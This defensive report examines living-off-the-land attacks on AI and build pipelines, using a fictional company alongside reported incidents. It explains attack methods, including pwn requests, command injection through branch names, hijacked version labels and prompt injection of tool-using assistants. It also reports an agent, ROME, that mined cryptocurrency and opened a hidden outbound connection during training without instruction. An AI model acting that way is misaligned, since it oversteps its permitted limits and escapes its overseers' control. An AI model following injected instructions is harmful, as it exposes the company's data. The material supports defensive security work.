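# Living-off-the-land attacks on AI pipelines: how legitimate tools are misused and how to tell misuse from authorised work

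## What a living-off-the-land attack is, and what an AI pipeline consists of

A living-off-the-land attack is an intrusion carried out mainly with tools, accounts and permissions the victim already has. The intruder brings little or no malware (harmful software) and instead signs in with a stolen password, runs the administrators' own programs, or starts a job that the victim's systems already run every week. An AI pipeline is the chain of automated steps that collects data, trains or adapts a model, releases it, and supplies it with information while it is in use. Pipelines suit this kind of intruder because their programs run unattended, have standing access to code, data and passwords, and start other programs. Someone reviewing an operation in a pipeline will often find nothing wrong with the program that ran, so they need to check whether anyone with the authority to order the operation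 did so.

### Where the term comes from

The security company Armor credits the idea to *Living Off the Land* (Campbell and Graeber, 2013), a talk given at the DerbyCon conference on 28 September 2013. The talk addressed a problem for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks as an exercise. Antivirus products, lists of permitted programs and watchful administrators could all catch the tools that testers brought with them. Campbell and Graeber proposed instead using tools that Windows already contains, including PowerShell (a scripting language), Wmic (a program for querying and controlling computers) and Netsh (a program for network settings). They argued that an intruder could use these to record keystrokes, copy stored password hashes and move on to other machines, "all without introducing a single binary" (a compiled program file).

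That claim covers only new program files. The talk also relied on PowerSploit, a collection of attack scripts for PowerShell, so the intruder did bring some tools. The phrase "using mostly the tools present in a target environment", from the announcement of a sequel, DerbyCon's *Living Off the Land 2* (2016), is more careful and fits nearly every real case.

Others have used the term for the misuse of stolen accounts as well as legitimate programs. SecureWorks' *Living Off the Land* reviewed a year of the company's responses to targeted attacks. In over half of the cases, the attackers had used compromised credentials to get in through the victim's own remote access. *Survivalism*, a study of Windows malware by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, found no consensus on what the term covers. It adopted a broad definition that includes any program with a recognised legitimate use that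 an attacker employs, either to do the harm directly or as a step towards it. This covers signed administration tools that an attacker can easily install, even where the victim did not have them.

The closest thing to an official account of living off the land is the joint guidance published in February 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and nine other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA released it with an advisory about Chinese state-sponsored intruders who had kept lasting access to American critical infrastructure. The agencies describe living off the land as the abuse of native tools and processes, and give three reasons why it works. Many organisations have no baseline of normal activity to compare new activity against. The attacks leave few of the usual clues, such as the fingerprint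 of a known malicious file. Attackers also don't have to develop their own tools.

Part of the evidence comes from CISA's red teams, staff who attack networks with the owner's agreement. They frequently used publicly known living-off-the-land (LOTL) techniques, and defenders rarely noticed. The agencies warn administrators against assuming that a legitimate tool is safe for everyone to run. They also write, "There is no foolproof solution to fully prevent or detect LOTL activity."

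Security companies' own figures suggest that living-off-the-land attacks are now common. CrowdStrike classed 82% of its detections in 2025 as malware-free, compared with 51% in 2020, according to its executive summary. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) reports that built-in tools appeared in 84% of the high-severity incidents recorded by Bitdefender. The two companies' percentages measure different things, since a malware-free detection may involve only the use of a stolen password, and an incident involving built-in tools may also involve malware. None of these figures is specific to AI pipelines.

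### From borrowed programs to borrowed services

A PowerShell script runs on a particular computer, where monitoring software can watch it. But much of a company's work now happens in hosted services, which employees and programs operate by sending requests, and an intruder with a valid account can send the same requests. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, calls this "living-off-the-cloud". The 2024 guidance from CISA and its partners already listed such methods, including setting a cloud automation service to run the intruder's script whenever some event occurs, sometimes under an account with more rights than the intruder has. Microsoft (2025) reported that a group it tracks as Storm-0501 had shifted its main effort from ransomware on victims' own computers to cloud-based extortion.

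In one case, Microsoft (2026) investigated an intruder it calls Storm-2949, who probably posed as IT support and talked employees into approving sign-in prompts for a password reset the intruder had started. One of the captured accounts held the Owner role over a key vault, the cloud service in which the victim kept passwords and other secrets. Within four minutes the intruder had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. The intruder then added a firewall rule to let themselves into a database, logged in with credentials from the vault, copied data out and deleted the rule. An administrator might take any of these steps on an ordinary day. The steps left entries in the cloud provider's management and access records, showing a change of settings, a burst of reads and a rule that existed only briefly.

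Build systems offer the same opportunity. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* lists the manipulation of CI/CD pipelines among the things intruders do once inside. CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery, is automation that tests, builds and releases software when code changes. A public catalogue called "Living Off the Pipeline" covers this kind of misuse and appears on Context Awesome's list of similar collections.

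AI services are the newest addition. Recorded Future saw growing interest in language models that victims host in the cloud, both for profit and as a way to get further into a network. CrowdStrike counts more than 90 organisations whose legitimate AI tools attackers exploited. The phrase "living off the AI" comes from a SecurityWeek column, *Living off the AI*, in which Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks describes attacks that use a company's approved AI workflows, identities and connectors. For example, a document with hidden instructions might lead an assistant to search internal files and send out what it finds. Maor presents most of these as techniques to expect and ties few of them to a named victim, so the column is more useful for learning what kinds of attack to expect than for estimating how often they happen.

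Attackers have also begun to use their own AI. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers' autonomous AI agents used standard tools to carry out intrusions across several platforms. Maor, by contrast, is concerned with the victim's agents.

### The parts of an AI pipeline

In *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks*, Gazzillo traces automated software building to Make, a program from the 1970s, and uses "pipeline code" for any instructions that automate the production of software, as opposed to the code that ends up in the product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecMLOps* that teams running models in production adopt CI/CD and add continuous training, because a model needs retraining and testing as circumstances change. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, divides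 this cycle into nine stages, from planning to monitoring. In its *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, continuous training means that new data can automatically trigger data preparation, retraining, validation and redeployment. This matters for authorisation because a retrained model may reach customers without the code change, made under a person's name, that normally starts a software release.

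The table follows the pipeline in order. Reach depends on how a company has set up its pipeline, so the last column describes a common arrangement.

| Part | What it does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Stores code, settings and workflows (files that tell the CI/CD system which steps to run, on which event and with which permissions) | Every automated step that takes its instructions from those files |
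| CI/CD | Tests and builds software on a runner, the machine that carries out a workflow's steps | Source code, finished files and the credentials for publishing them |
| Data-preparation jobs | Read raw data, clean or convert it and write it where training or search will use it | Raw customer records, and write access to the training data |
| Orchestration and training | Schedules jobs, spreads them over many machines and trains or adapts the model | Large amounts of computing power, the training data and storage credentials |
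| Model registry | Keeps each version of the model and records which one is approved | All model files, and indirectly whatever the release step installs next |
| Release | Puts the approved version into service | The live servers and their settings |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Fetches passages from a document store for the model to use in its answer; retrieval connectors link it to sources such as mail, tickets and shared files | Everything that the connectors' own credentials can read |

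Companies that host CI/CD runners isolate them from outsiders and from one another. Gazzillo points out that pipeline code running inside that boundary may use whatever the developer has given it, including credentials. An attacker who can change a workflow therefore doesn't need to break into the runner, because the runner will carry out the changed workflow as it would any other.

Quillmere, a fictional company used here as the running example, sells booking software to small hotels and has a support assistant that answers hotel staff's questions. The assistant is a freely available language model that Quillmere retrains every week on recent support tickets to keep it current with the product. At 1 a.m. on Sunday, the scheduler starts a job that reads the week's closed tickets, removes guests' names and writes the rest to storage. A training job follows at 3 a.m. If the new model passes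 its tests, it goes into the registry, and one of two engineers approves the release on Monday morning. To answer a customer's question, the assistant also searches the ticket system and the company's shared files through two connectors. The file connector can read every folder because nobody has found the time to work out which ones the assistant needs.

### Machine identities, roles and tokens

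Quillmere's Sunday jobs can't type a password or confirm a sign-in on a phone, so each runs under a machine identity, which is an account or role for a program rather than a person. A role is a set of permissions, such as "may read tickets and write to training storage", that an administrator can attach to many identities. A program proves to a service which identity it is using by presenting an access token, a string of characters that a sign-in system issues. The token usually works for anyone who holds it.

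Machine identities attract intruders because, as CISA and its partners note, these accounts commonly lack the second sign-in step that companies require of people. CISA and its partners also describe the instance metadata service, a cloud facility from which a program on a rented machine can obtain credentials without signing in. The service lets developers avoid storing passwords in their code, but an intruder who can run code on that machine can also obtain credentials from it.

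A token gives its holder only the permissions of the identity it was issued for. On one of the victim's virtual machines, Storm-2949 ran a script that requested a token for the machine's own identity and tried to use it on the vault. According to Microsoft, the attempt failed because that identity had no right to read the secrets. Storm-2949 instead got into the vault through the employee's account with the Owner role.

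At Quillmere, most of the Sunday run uses a single token. The preparation job obtains it at 1 a.m., valid for twelve hours, and uses it to read tickets and write to storage. It then leaves the token in the settings of the training job, which has to read the same storage, and the training job leaves it for the testing job. Sharing the token saved an engineer an afternoon's work, but it also lets the training job read raw tickets, including guests' names, which it doesn't need. The storage log records all three jobs under the preparation identity. If someone copies the token from the training machine at 4 a.m., anything they read before it expires at 1 p.m. will be logged under that identity too, which is a large part of why such misuse is hard to see.

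### Where the boundary lies

In a living-off-the-land attack, Quillmere's scheduler works as its makers intended and the library is the one the engineers chose, but the person giving the instructions has no right to give them. Two related kinds of attack work differently. An attacker can exploit a software flaw, for example by sending the scheduler a malformed request that makes it run the attacker's code. An attacker can also publish a malicious package, by uploading a library that contains harmful code to a public index and waiting for Quillmere to install it.

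Real intrusions rarely involve only one kind of attack. According to the 2024 guidance from CISA and other agencies, flaws and unsafe default settings often make living off the land possible, and attackers who break in through an internet-facing server frequently turn to built-in tools straight afterwards. Malware also uses such tools. In a collection of 31.8 million samples, Barr-Smith and colleagues found that an average of 9.41% used programs already on the system. The figure was 26.26% in the set from advanced groups, many of them state-sponsored.

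Some intrusions combine legitimate tools already in the environment with software the intruder brings in. A rough test for whether these count as living off the land is whether the intrusion would have largely succeeded without the added software. Storm-2949 also tried to weaken the antivirus on several virtual machines and brought in ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-access program. According to Microsoft, the intruder got little of value from those machines and took most of the data through cloud storage, the database and the web application. Nearly all of the theft depended on the cloud's management functions and would have happened without ScreenConnect, so the case counts as a living-off-the-land attack.

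The Codecov breach combined a familiar kind of supply-chain attack with a living-off-the-land attack. Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover, and many developers had set their pipelines to download and run it automatically. Gazzillo recounts that attackers altered the tool's script at its source, and customers' pipelines then sent their own credentials to the attackers' server. Altering the script was the supply-chain attack, and the living-off-the-land attack followed when the script ran inside thousands of pipelines with permissions the customers themselves had granted.

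Gazzillo instead classifies the whole episode as a pipeline code attack, because malicious instructions entered the pipeline and information flowed where it should not. That grouping is sensible for someone designing defences against changed pipeline code, but it leaves out an intruder who changes no code and starts Quillmere's preparation job on a Wednesday with a copied token.

Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it so that the model acts on the attacker's instructions. It counts as a living-off-the-land attack whenever the model can use tools. For example, a support ticket might induce Quillmere's assistant to search the shared files for passwords. The attacker supplies only the text of the ticket, and the assistant uses Quillmere's own search, connector and credentials.

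## Why misuse of pipeline tools looks like ordinary work

A pipeline's logs mostly record which identity used which tool and when, and a living-off-the-land attack leaves the same entries as legitimate work. Seven properties of AI pipelines explain why. For each property, this section describes an authorised event and a malicious event at Quillmere that produce the same log line, and gives the missing fact that would tell them apart.

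### Running new code is the tool's purpose

The machines that train models run unknown programs all day, because researchers submit new code whenever they try something, so an unknown program there is weaker evidence of an attack than it would be on an accountant's computer. According to the *Security* page of the documentation for Ray, an orchestration framework, Ray "faithfully executes code" and doesn't distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). Kinetic, a tool that runs Python code on rented Google machines, likewise doesn't monitor what submitted code does and treats everyone who can submit a job as trusted, according to its *Security and Threat Model*.

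On Thursday afternoon, Quillmere's scheduler records `job finetune-test submitted by j.marsh: accepted`. Marsh, an engineer, may be trying a new training setting, or an intruder with Marsh's password may have submitted a job that searches the machine for credentials. The log entry does not record whether Marsh meant this code to run.

### Many people and jobs share one identity

When an engineer approves a release, an automated account at Quillmere updates the version number in the code repository, and the log shows `release-bot pushed 1 change`. An intruder who has copied the bot's credential can push their own change and leave the same entry. The entry doesn't show who, or which job, used the credential.

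This happened to Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious code leaked credentials from the company's runners on 11 May. Staff replaced the credentials they believed stolen but missed one. On the morning of 14 May, an attacker made the first malicious change through the company's delivery bot, and that afternoon began copying the company's repositories. The security team learned of the attack on 16 May from a ransom demand.

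Cloud providers offer a partial remedy. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that administrators can require anyone who takes on a shared role to supply a "source identity", which then appears in the log for the whole session, even if the session switches to another role. AWS doesn't control what goes into this field, so the company must ensure that its sign-in system fills it in reliably. The role session name, which appears in the same log entries, is easier to abuse. Wiz's *AWS Console Session Traceability* points out that callers can enter any text they choose, so an intruder can use someone else's name.

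Even a correct account name doesn't show who used the account. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, in which an attacker used stolen tokens for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to plant a secret-stealing script in other people's repositories. In 173 cases the attacker proposed changes through tokens that GitHub had issued to a hosting company's app. GitHub displayed the account's owner as the author, and only a field in its underlying record showed that the proposal had come through the app.

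### Machines disappear after each job

Many CI/CD services give each job a fresh runner and delete it afterwards, and companies often rent training machines only for as long as a job lasts. This stops leftovers from one job affecting the next, but it also destroys the memory, temporary files and command history that an investigator would want to examine.

Quillmere's log for one Tuesday contains `runner created 14:02, job succeeded, runner deleted 14:09`. An engineer testing a new version of a library would leave this line, and so would an intruder whose workflow spent the seven minutes collecting publishing credentials. The log doesn't show which commands ran on the machine, and any record of them was deleted with the runner unless it had already been copied elsewhere.

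The CI/CD service normally keeps its own record of the run after the machine is gone, but an intruder with enough rights can delete that too. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that used stolen GitHub tokens to plant more than 13,500 branches (separate lines of changes to a repository's code) through over 850 accounts. Each branch held a workflow written to print the repository's secrets into its own log. When a workflow ran, the attackers' tool downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. The attacker in the wfx campaign usually undid the change and deleted the run within a minute, which left a gap in the run numbers.

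### Heavy use at odd hours is normal

At 2:10 a.m. one Sunday, Quillmere's data-preparation identity reads 212,000 tickets, a full year's worth. An engineer may have found that the filter was failing to catch some guests' names and rerun the job on the whole year. An intruder with a copied token may be collecting the tickets to sell. The storage log shows `data-prep read 212,000 objects` in both cases. To distinguish them, an investigator needs to know whether anyone asked for the year to be reprocessed, which the log doesn't record.

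In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's attack-simulation team showed that an intruder needs little beyond valid credentials. They used such credentials and the platforms' own functions to export training data from BigML and models from Google's Vertex AI, two services for building and running models. They also noted a lack of public rules for detecting such misuse. Their work was a demonstration, so it establishes that the method is feasible but not how often criminals use it.

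### Traffic goes to services the company already trusts

In the Gheist campaign, attackers sent stolen secrets out through GitHub's own API, which developers' tools use constantly. Network monitoring therefore had no unfamiliar server to detect.

Cloud storage creates a similar problem. Quillmere's training machine saves the finished model every week, and the network log shows `14 GB sent to cloud storage`. An intruder who copies the model to their own account with the same provider can produce the same line, because the log doesn't show who owns the receiving account. CISA and its partner agencies warn that many organisations allow traffic to whole ranges of cloud providers' addresses, even though anyone, including attackers, can rent space there.

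### Experiments change constantly

A new kind of activity stands out in a payroll system, which does much the same thing every month, but model developers regularly try new things as part of their work. When Quillmere's scheduler shows `new job answer-ranking: reads shared-files`, an engineer may be testing whether the company's product guides improve the assistant's answers, or an intruder may have chosen a plausible name for a job that copies contracts. In either case, the job has no history to compare it with. To tell which it is, a reviewer needs to know whether someone planned the experiment and agreed which folders it could use.

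SentinelOne's *Living Off the Pipeline* notes that in a build system, a malicious job under a valid account on a trusted runner may appear legitimate unless the account clearly departs from its role. A researcher's role is so broad that few jobs clearly depart from it. CISA and its partners add that security staff often work apart from the IT teams whose behaviour they have to judge. In a company that trains models, the person who receives an alert may therefore not know which experiments are under way.

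### The company's own AI agents work at machine speed

Hundreds of requests in a minute used to suggest that a script was using an employee's account, but now the employee may have given the work to an AI agent. At Quillmere, the log entry `assistant searched shared-files 340 times in 2 minutes` could result from an engineer's request to find every help page with an old price, or from a prompt injection in a support ticket. The entry doesn't show which instruction set off the searches or who wrote it.

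An AI agent can misuse its tools even when nobody has instructed it to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a model that its developers were teaching to carry out tasks with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a break-in, but the violations kept recurring without a clear pattern. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It had diverted processors to mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside address, though its tasks included no instruction to do either.

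### Permitted is not the same as authorised

In every Quillmere pair, the company's systems correctly accepted both requests under their own rules. A system permits an operation when its access rules allow the requesting identity to carry it out. An organisation authorises an operation when someone entitled to decide wants it done for a particular purpose and on particular data. ROME's training environment permitted the agent to run code on powerful processors, but nobody had authorised it to mine cryptocurrency. An operation can also be authorised but not permitted, as when an engineer has approval to erase a guest's records but lacks the necessary role.

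Granting a permission does not usually mean approving every use of it, because most permissions are far broader than the task they are granted for. According to GitHub's documentation, cited in The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026), anyone with write access to a repository can read every secret configured in it. A company may give a contractor write access to correct its help pages without meaning to share the publishing credentials configured in the same repository. But when a permission covers one task for a few minutes, granting it comes close to approving the task.

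A valid token, a valid signature and an approved tool establish only that the system permitted the operation, though each can reassure a reviewer. A valid token, for example, is one that a service issued and still accepts, whoever holds it. The wfx attacker exploited no flaw in GitHub and, as StepSecurity puts it, used valid tokens "the way a developer would".

GitHub's response to such attacks shows why it helps to ask for authorisation separately. Since July 2026, when GitHub identifies a workflow run in a public repository as potentially malicious, it has held the run until someone with write access approves it. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. They found runs that had gone ahead in private repositories, where the hold doesn't apply.

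Signatures are more persuasive than tokens, but they can mislead for the same reason. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which system built a file, from which source and by which workflow. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a collection of programming libraries, all with genuine attestations. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets build security standards, the attackers first got their code into a store of files that TanStack's release workflow would reuse. When the workflow ran, the code took the workflow's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, so the packages would have passed a customer's check for the expected builder.

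SLSA argues that stricter isolation between builds would have prevented this attack. However, isolation guarantees only that a build system faithfully turns its source into a package, not that the source is what the developers intended.

The use of an approved tool offers even less assurance that work is authorised, because the tool runs an intruder's job the same way it runs an engineer's. SentinelOne describes attackers who broke into a company's TeamCity server, a CI/CD product, and added a harmless-looking build configuration. The company's build machine then ran it with full system rights and installed a backdoor. The attackers went unnoticed for more than a year. In another case, an attacker with a stolen service-account token created projects containing malicious setup scripts, and the victim's pipeline ran them automatically.

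### Whether the attacks are really hidden

A sceptic might reply that these attacks are visible in the platforms' logs, but nobody looks. Several incidents support this. Both of the workflow runs that published TanStack's malicious packages ended in failure, and according to SLSA's analysis, monitoring for packages published from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack instead learned of it from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026). The Gheist tool sent its requests to GitHub under the name "gheist", and audit logs show the runs finishing and then disappearing under that name. Victims' cloud logs also show the planted branches taking on cloud roles. Datadog Security Labs studied another campaign of GitHub token abuse, most of which looked like ordinary traffic, and concluded that defenders could find it by watching details such as the token type and source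 network.

These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because an attack that leaves no obvious clue is less likely to reach a public report. Attackers can also remove the clues. Two days into the wfx campaign, the attacker began sending stolen data only to a Telegram chat, so blocking the published server addresses no longer worked. CISA and its partners found that default logging settings miss some activity and that some vendors charge extra for the logs that would reveal it. Even when the activity is logged, it can be hard to find among the routine entries from service accounts.

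Better logging and closer checks would largely solve the problems of deleted machines and trusted destinations. Quillmere could copy each runner's log to separate storage while the job is running, and it could check whether the 14 GB arrived in its own account. These measures would only partly solve the problem of shared identities, because a source identity narrows the search to one account but doesn't show whether a thief is using it. For AI agents, much depends on whether the company keeps their instructions. ROME's developers had the task prompts, so they could tell that nobody had ordered the mining.

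The sceptic's reply fails for new code, heavy use and changing experiments. Alerts on all of these would mostly flag harmless work, and reading the log entries more carefully wouldn't settle the doubtful cases. A reviewer at Quillmere could study every log line about the 212,000 tickets and still not know whether anyone had asked for them, because two engineers might have agreed on it over lunch without writing it down.

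## Misuse of build and release systems

Most public evidence about living-off-the-land attacks on pipelines comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. Outsiders can read a public project's workflows and often its run logs, so researchers can reconstruct an attack without the victim's help. The same attacks would work in a private build system, but fewer people would hear about them.

### How a workflow starts and what it receives

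A workflow file lists the events that start the workflow. Common ones are a change to the code, a proposed change (GitHub calls this a pull request), a new bug report or comment, a time of day, and the end of another workflow. When one of these events occurs, the CI/CD service starts a runner and carries out the steps in the file. The first step usually copies the project's code onto the machine.

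Strangers can cause some of these events. Suppose Quillmere publishes the code of the booking form that hotels put on their websites. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug in the form, or copy the repository, change the copy and propose that Quillmere adopt the change. Quillmere wants its tests to run on the proposal before an engineer reviews it, so its pipeline has to run a stranger's code.

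GitHub has two triggers for proposals. `pull_request` gives the workflow an unprivileged token, according to an advisory carried by Openwall (2026). `pull_request_target` gives it the permissions and secrets of the repository that receives the proposal, according to StepSecurity. The more powerful trigger is useful for workflows that thank a contributor or label a proposal, because they need permission to write to the project. It becomes dangerous when the workflow also runs something from the proposal.

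Each run receives a temporary access token for the repository. The workflow file can make that token read-only or allow it to change code and publish releases. A workflow can also request secrets the project's owners have stored with the service, such as a publishing password.

An intruder with write access can push a new branch containing a workflow that starts on every push, and the service will run it immediately, without anyone having to accept a proposal. Singh (2026), in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*, describes an attacker who did this through two automated accounts at HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers. The attacker merged nothing into the main code. They first took the secrets out over network connections, then through artifacts (files that a run saves for later download), and finally through the run logs, which the Gheist attackers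 also used.

In May 2026, an automated campaign called Megalodon pushed 5,718 malicious commits (saved sets of changes) to 5,561 repositories within six hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Once a job is running, its secrets may sit in several places on the runner. Workflows commonly put them in environment variables, named values that any program in the same step can read. The program that controls the job also keeps secrets in memory, which is where the TanStack attackers found the workflow's identity token. Older research by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that GitHub's standard component for copying code onto a runner saved the access token by default in a hidden folder beside that code. Developers often uploaded the whole folder containing the code as an artifact, including the token.

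Runs can also share a cache, which stores files so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. Even a cache with no secrets can help an intruder, because a run with few permissions can leave a file there that a run with more permissions later uses. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, by adnanthekhan, describes such a route into Angular, Google's toolkit for building web applications. The route began with a flaw in a workflow in a less important repository, where running code had no direct impact. Google has since fixed the problem.

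### Running an outsider's code with the project's secrets

A "pwn request" is an attack on a workflow that starts with the privileged trigger, copies the code from an outsider's pull request onto the runner and runs it. The outsider's code then has access to the project's token and secrets, often before anyone at the project has looked at the pull request.

StepSecurity analysed several of these attacks. One vulnerable workflow ran a quality-checking program taken from the proposal, so the attacker only had to rewrite that program. In another project, akri, the attacker modified a script that reported the version number, adding a command to download and run a program.

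If this happened at Quillmere, the log would show `quality-check started by proposal 212: succeeded`, as it would for an honest contributor. But the run record would show which trigger started the run and which commit it used. A privileged trigger combined with a commit from someone else's copy of the repository is worth checking, whatever the result. The proposal is also evidence, because it contains the code that ran.

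Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub workflow that was vulnerable because it used a dangerous trigger or let outsiders insert text into a command. Most of these weaknesses may never have led to a break-in. Orca Security reported in September 2025 that its researchers had exploited workflow flaws across thousands of repositories, including projects maintained by Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA.

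Success rates vary widely between campaigns. Hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign, ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted, according to Datadog. In the wfx campaign of November 2026, attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open proposals in 61,764 repositories (TechRadar, *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*). The secret-stealing program ran in more than 1,800 of them (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*), or about 3%, but this was still far more victims than hackerbot-claw reached. The success rates probably differ because hackerbot-claw looked for repositories with a known weakness, while the wfx attackers tried almost everyone.

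### Text that becomes part of a command

A workflow can be vulnerable even if it never runs a proposal's code. Many workflows copy a title, a branch name or a comment into a command, for example to write "Testing branch fix-calendar" in a log. If the workflow pastes the text in directly, the shell (the program that interprets commands) treats it as part of the command, and will run any command that a stranger has put in the branch name.

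HEAL Security describes two attempts by an automated attacker. The attacker targeted Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent repository by hiding instructions in a branch name, which the workflow then wrote to a file. It also targeted a scanner maintained by Datadog, putting encoded commands in the names of submitted files and starting the workflow with a comment. Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours.

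In the Microsoft attempt, a step that normally finished in milliseconds took 2 minutes and 38 seconds. A slow network could cause the same delay, so the delay alone doesn't prove misuse. The branch name is stronger evidence because no honest contributor has a reason to put shell commands in it. The run record keeps the name even if the attacker deletes the branch.

### Build tools that run their configuration files

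Many build tools run instructions in their configuration files or load extra programs that the files name, though developers tend to think of these files as lists of preferences. The security company Boost Security lists such tools in the "Living Off the Pipeline" catalogue. To misuse one, an attacker needs control over something it reads, such as a settings file or an environment variable, but does not need to change the workflow file.

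Boost Security's *Exploiting CI/CD with Style(lint)* sorts the tools into six main methods:

- Some tools let a configuration file replace the tool itself with another program. Boost Security considers this rare but dangerous.
- Style checkers and formatters often load plugins that the project's settings name. This is the most frequent method.
- Task runners such as Make carry out commands written in the project's own files.
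- Build tools run code, or read files they shouldn't, while they assemble the program.
- Test tools run the tests, which are themselves programs that a contributor can change.
- A workflow may call a component stored in the same repository, which a proposal can overwrite.

The catalogue also covers two less direct routes, which work when a workflow later runs the project's code or installs the libraries the project lists. The HashiCorp attacker used the method for test tools, pushing test files written to steal secrets.

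At Quillmere, a proposal titled "Fix Dutch translation" might correct two words and also change the style checker's settings to load a new plugin. The log would show `style-check: passed`, and an engineer who checked the workflow file would find it unchanged. The list of changed files is the useful trace because it would include the style checker's settings, which a translation fix shouldn't need to change.

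The catalogue describes what tools can do and doesn't measure how often attackers use them. The risk also depends on what the job can access. An attacker gains very little from a malicious plugin in a job with an unprivileged token and no secrets, unless the plugin can affect a later job through a cache or artifact.

### Moved version labels

Most teams build their workflows partly from other projects' shared components, which they refer to by a version label such as "version 3". The label points to a particular commit, and the component's maintainers can move it to a different one. They often do so for good reasons, such as giving every user the latest fix automatically.

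Someone with the maintainers' credentials can point the label at malicious code. The next time a user's workflow runs, it downloads and executes that code, even though nothing in the user's own repository has changed. Workflows that name the exact commit are not affected.

In May 2026, attackers redirected every version label of two components, issues-helper and maintain-one-comment, to a commit outside the project's normal history, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Hijacks actions-cool Tags*. The malicious code read credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to the attackers' server. A maintainer publishing a correction normally adds it to the project's history first, so a label that points outside that history is a strong sign of misuse. A user can spot a redirected label by comparing the commit a component resolved to in last week's log with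 the one in today's.

Cleaning up after such an attack means checking which code every tag points to. Zanki (2026), in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*, reports that two compromised GitHub Actions were re-enabled in September with their malicious tags intact, which again exposed thousands of repositories to the malware.

### Build servers and added runners

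An intruder can also use the build system's own management functions. In the TeamCity case that SentinelOne described, the attackers broke in through a flaw in a self-hosted server, used the build configuration, and later installed a backdoor. Only their use of the build configuration was living off the land, while the other two steps were conventional hacking.

In SentinelOne's case of the stolen service-account token, the attacker relied less on outside software. The token belonged to an account on GitLab, which hosts code and runs pipelines, and the attacker's setup scripts were written for Ansible, an ordinary tool for configuring servers.

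In both cases, a reviewer can learn more from the entry that records who created the job than from the record of the job running. SentinelOne recommends watching for pipelines that service accounts create or change, for jobs that use unfamiliar repositories and for workflows that open network tunnels. It is also suspicious if an account that has deployed the same three projects for two years creates a fourth at midnight.

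SentinelOne's third case involved runners. A company can register its own machines as runners, which is useful when a job needs hardware that the CI/CD service doesn't offer. Quillmere, for example, might register its training machine so that a workflow can test a new model on a graphics processor. In the campaign SentinelOne calls Sha1-Hulud, malware registered infected computers as runners under names the attackers chose. The attackers could then send jobs to those computers through GitHub without breaking in again. They also planted workflows that ran code whenever someone posted a comment in a repository's discussion pages.

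The registration makes this attack easier to detect than most of the others. Companies add runners far less often than they run jobs, and each new entry has a name and a time that someone can compare with a list of the company's machines. Quillmere has one training machine, so someone should ask about a second runner the day it appears.

### The TeamPCP campaign

A series of attacks in February and March 2026 combined several of these methods and involved Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Pipelines often run Trivy automatically, sometimes in jobs that also hold publishing credentials.

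An attacker stole a Trivy access token through a misconfigured workflow. Aqua then changed its credentials, but the change was incomplete and left a way to regain access. Grafana Labs made a similar mistake two months later.

On 19 March at 17:43 UTC, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy through Aqua's service account, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group's commit changed only workflow files. During the release build, a fake version of the component that copies a project's code onto a runner brought in the malicious source code. Anyone who read Trivy's source code, or built the program from it, would therefore have found nothing wrong, but the finished program files and container images (packages containing a program and everything it needs to run) were malicious. TeamPCP also moved 75 of the 76 version labels on trivy-action,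 the shared component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows.

The stolen credentials led to further victims, including LiteLLM, a Python library and server that programs use to send requests to AI models from many providers. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy for a security check without specifying a version. The job had access to more than 230 secrets, including keys for cloud services and model providers, database addresses and the password for publishing on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install libraries.

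In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) say they believe a malicious copy of Trivy ran during the security check and stole the publishing credentials. They blame three decisions: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, the release credentials were long-lived and stored in environment variables, and the pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a specific version.

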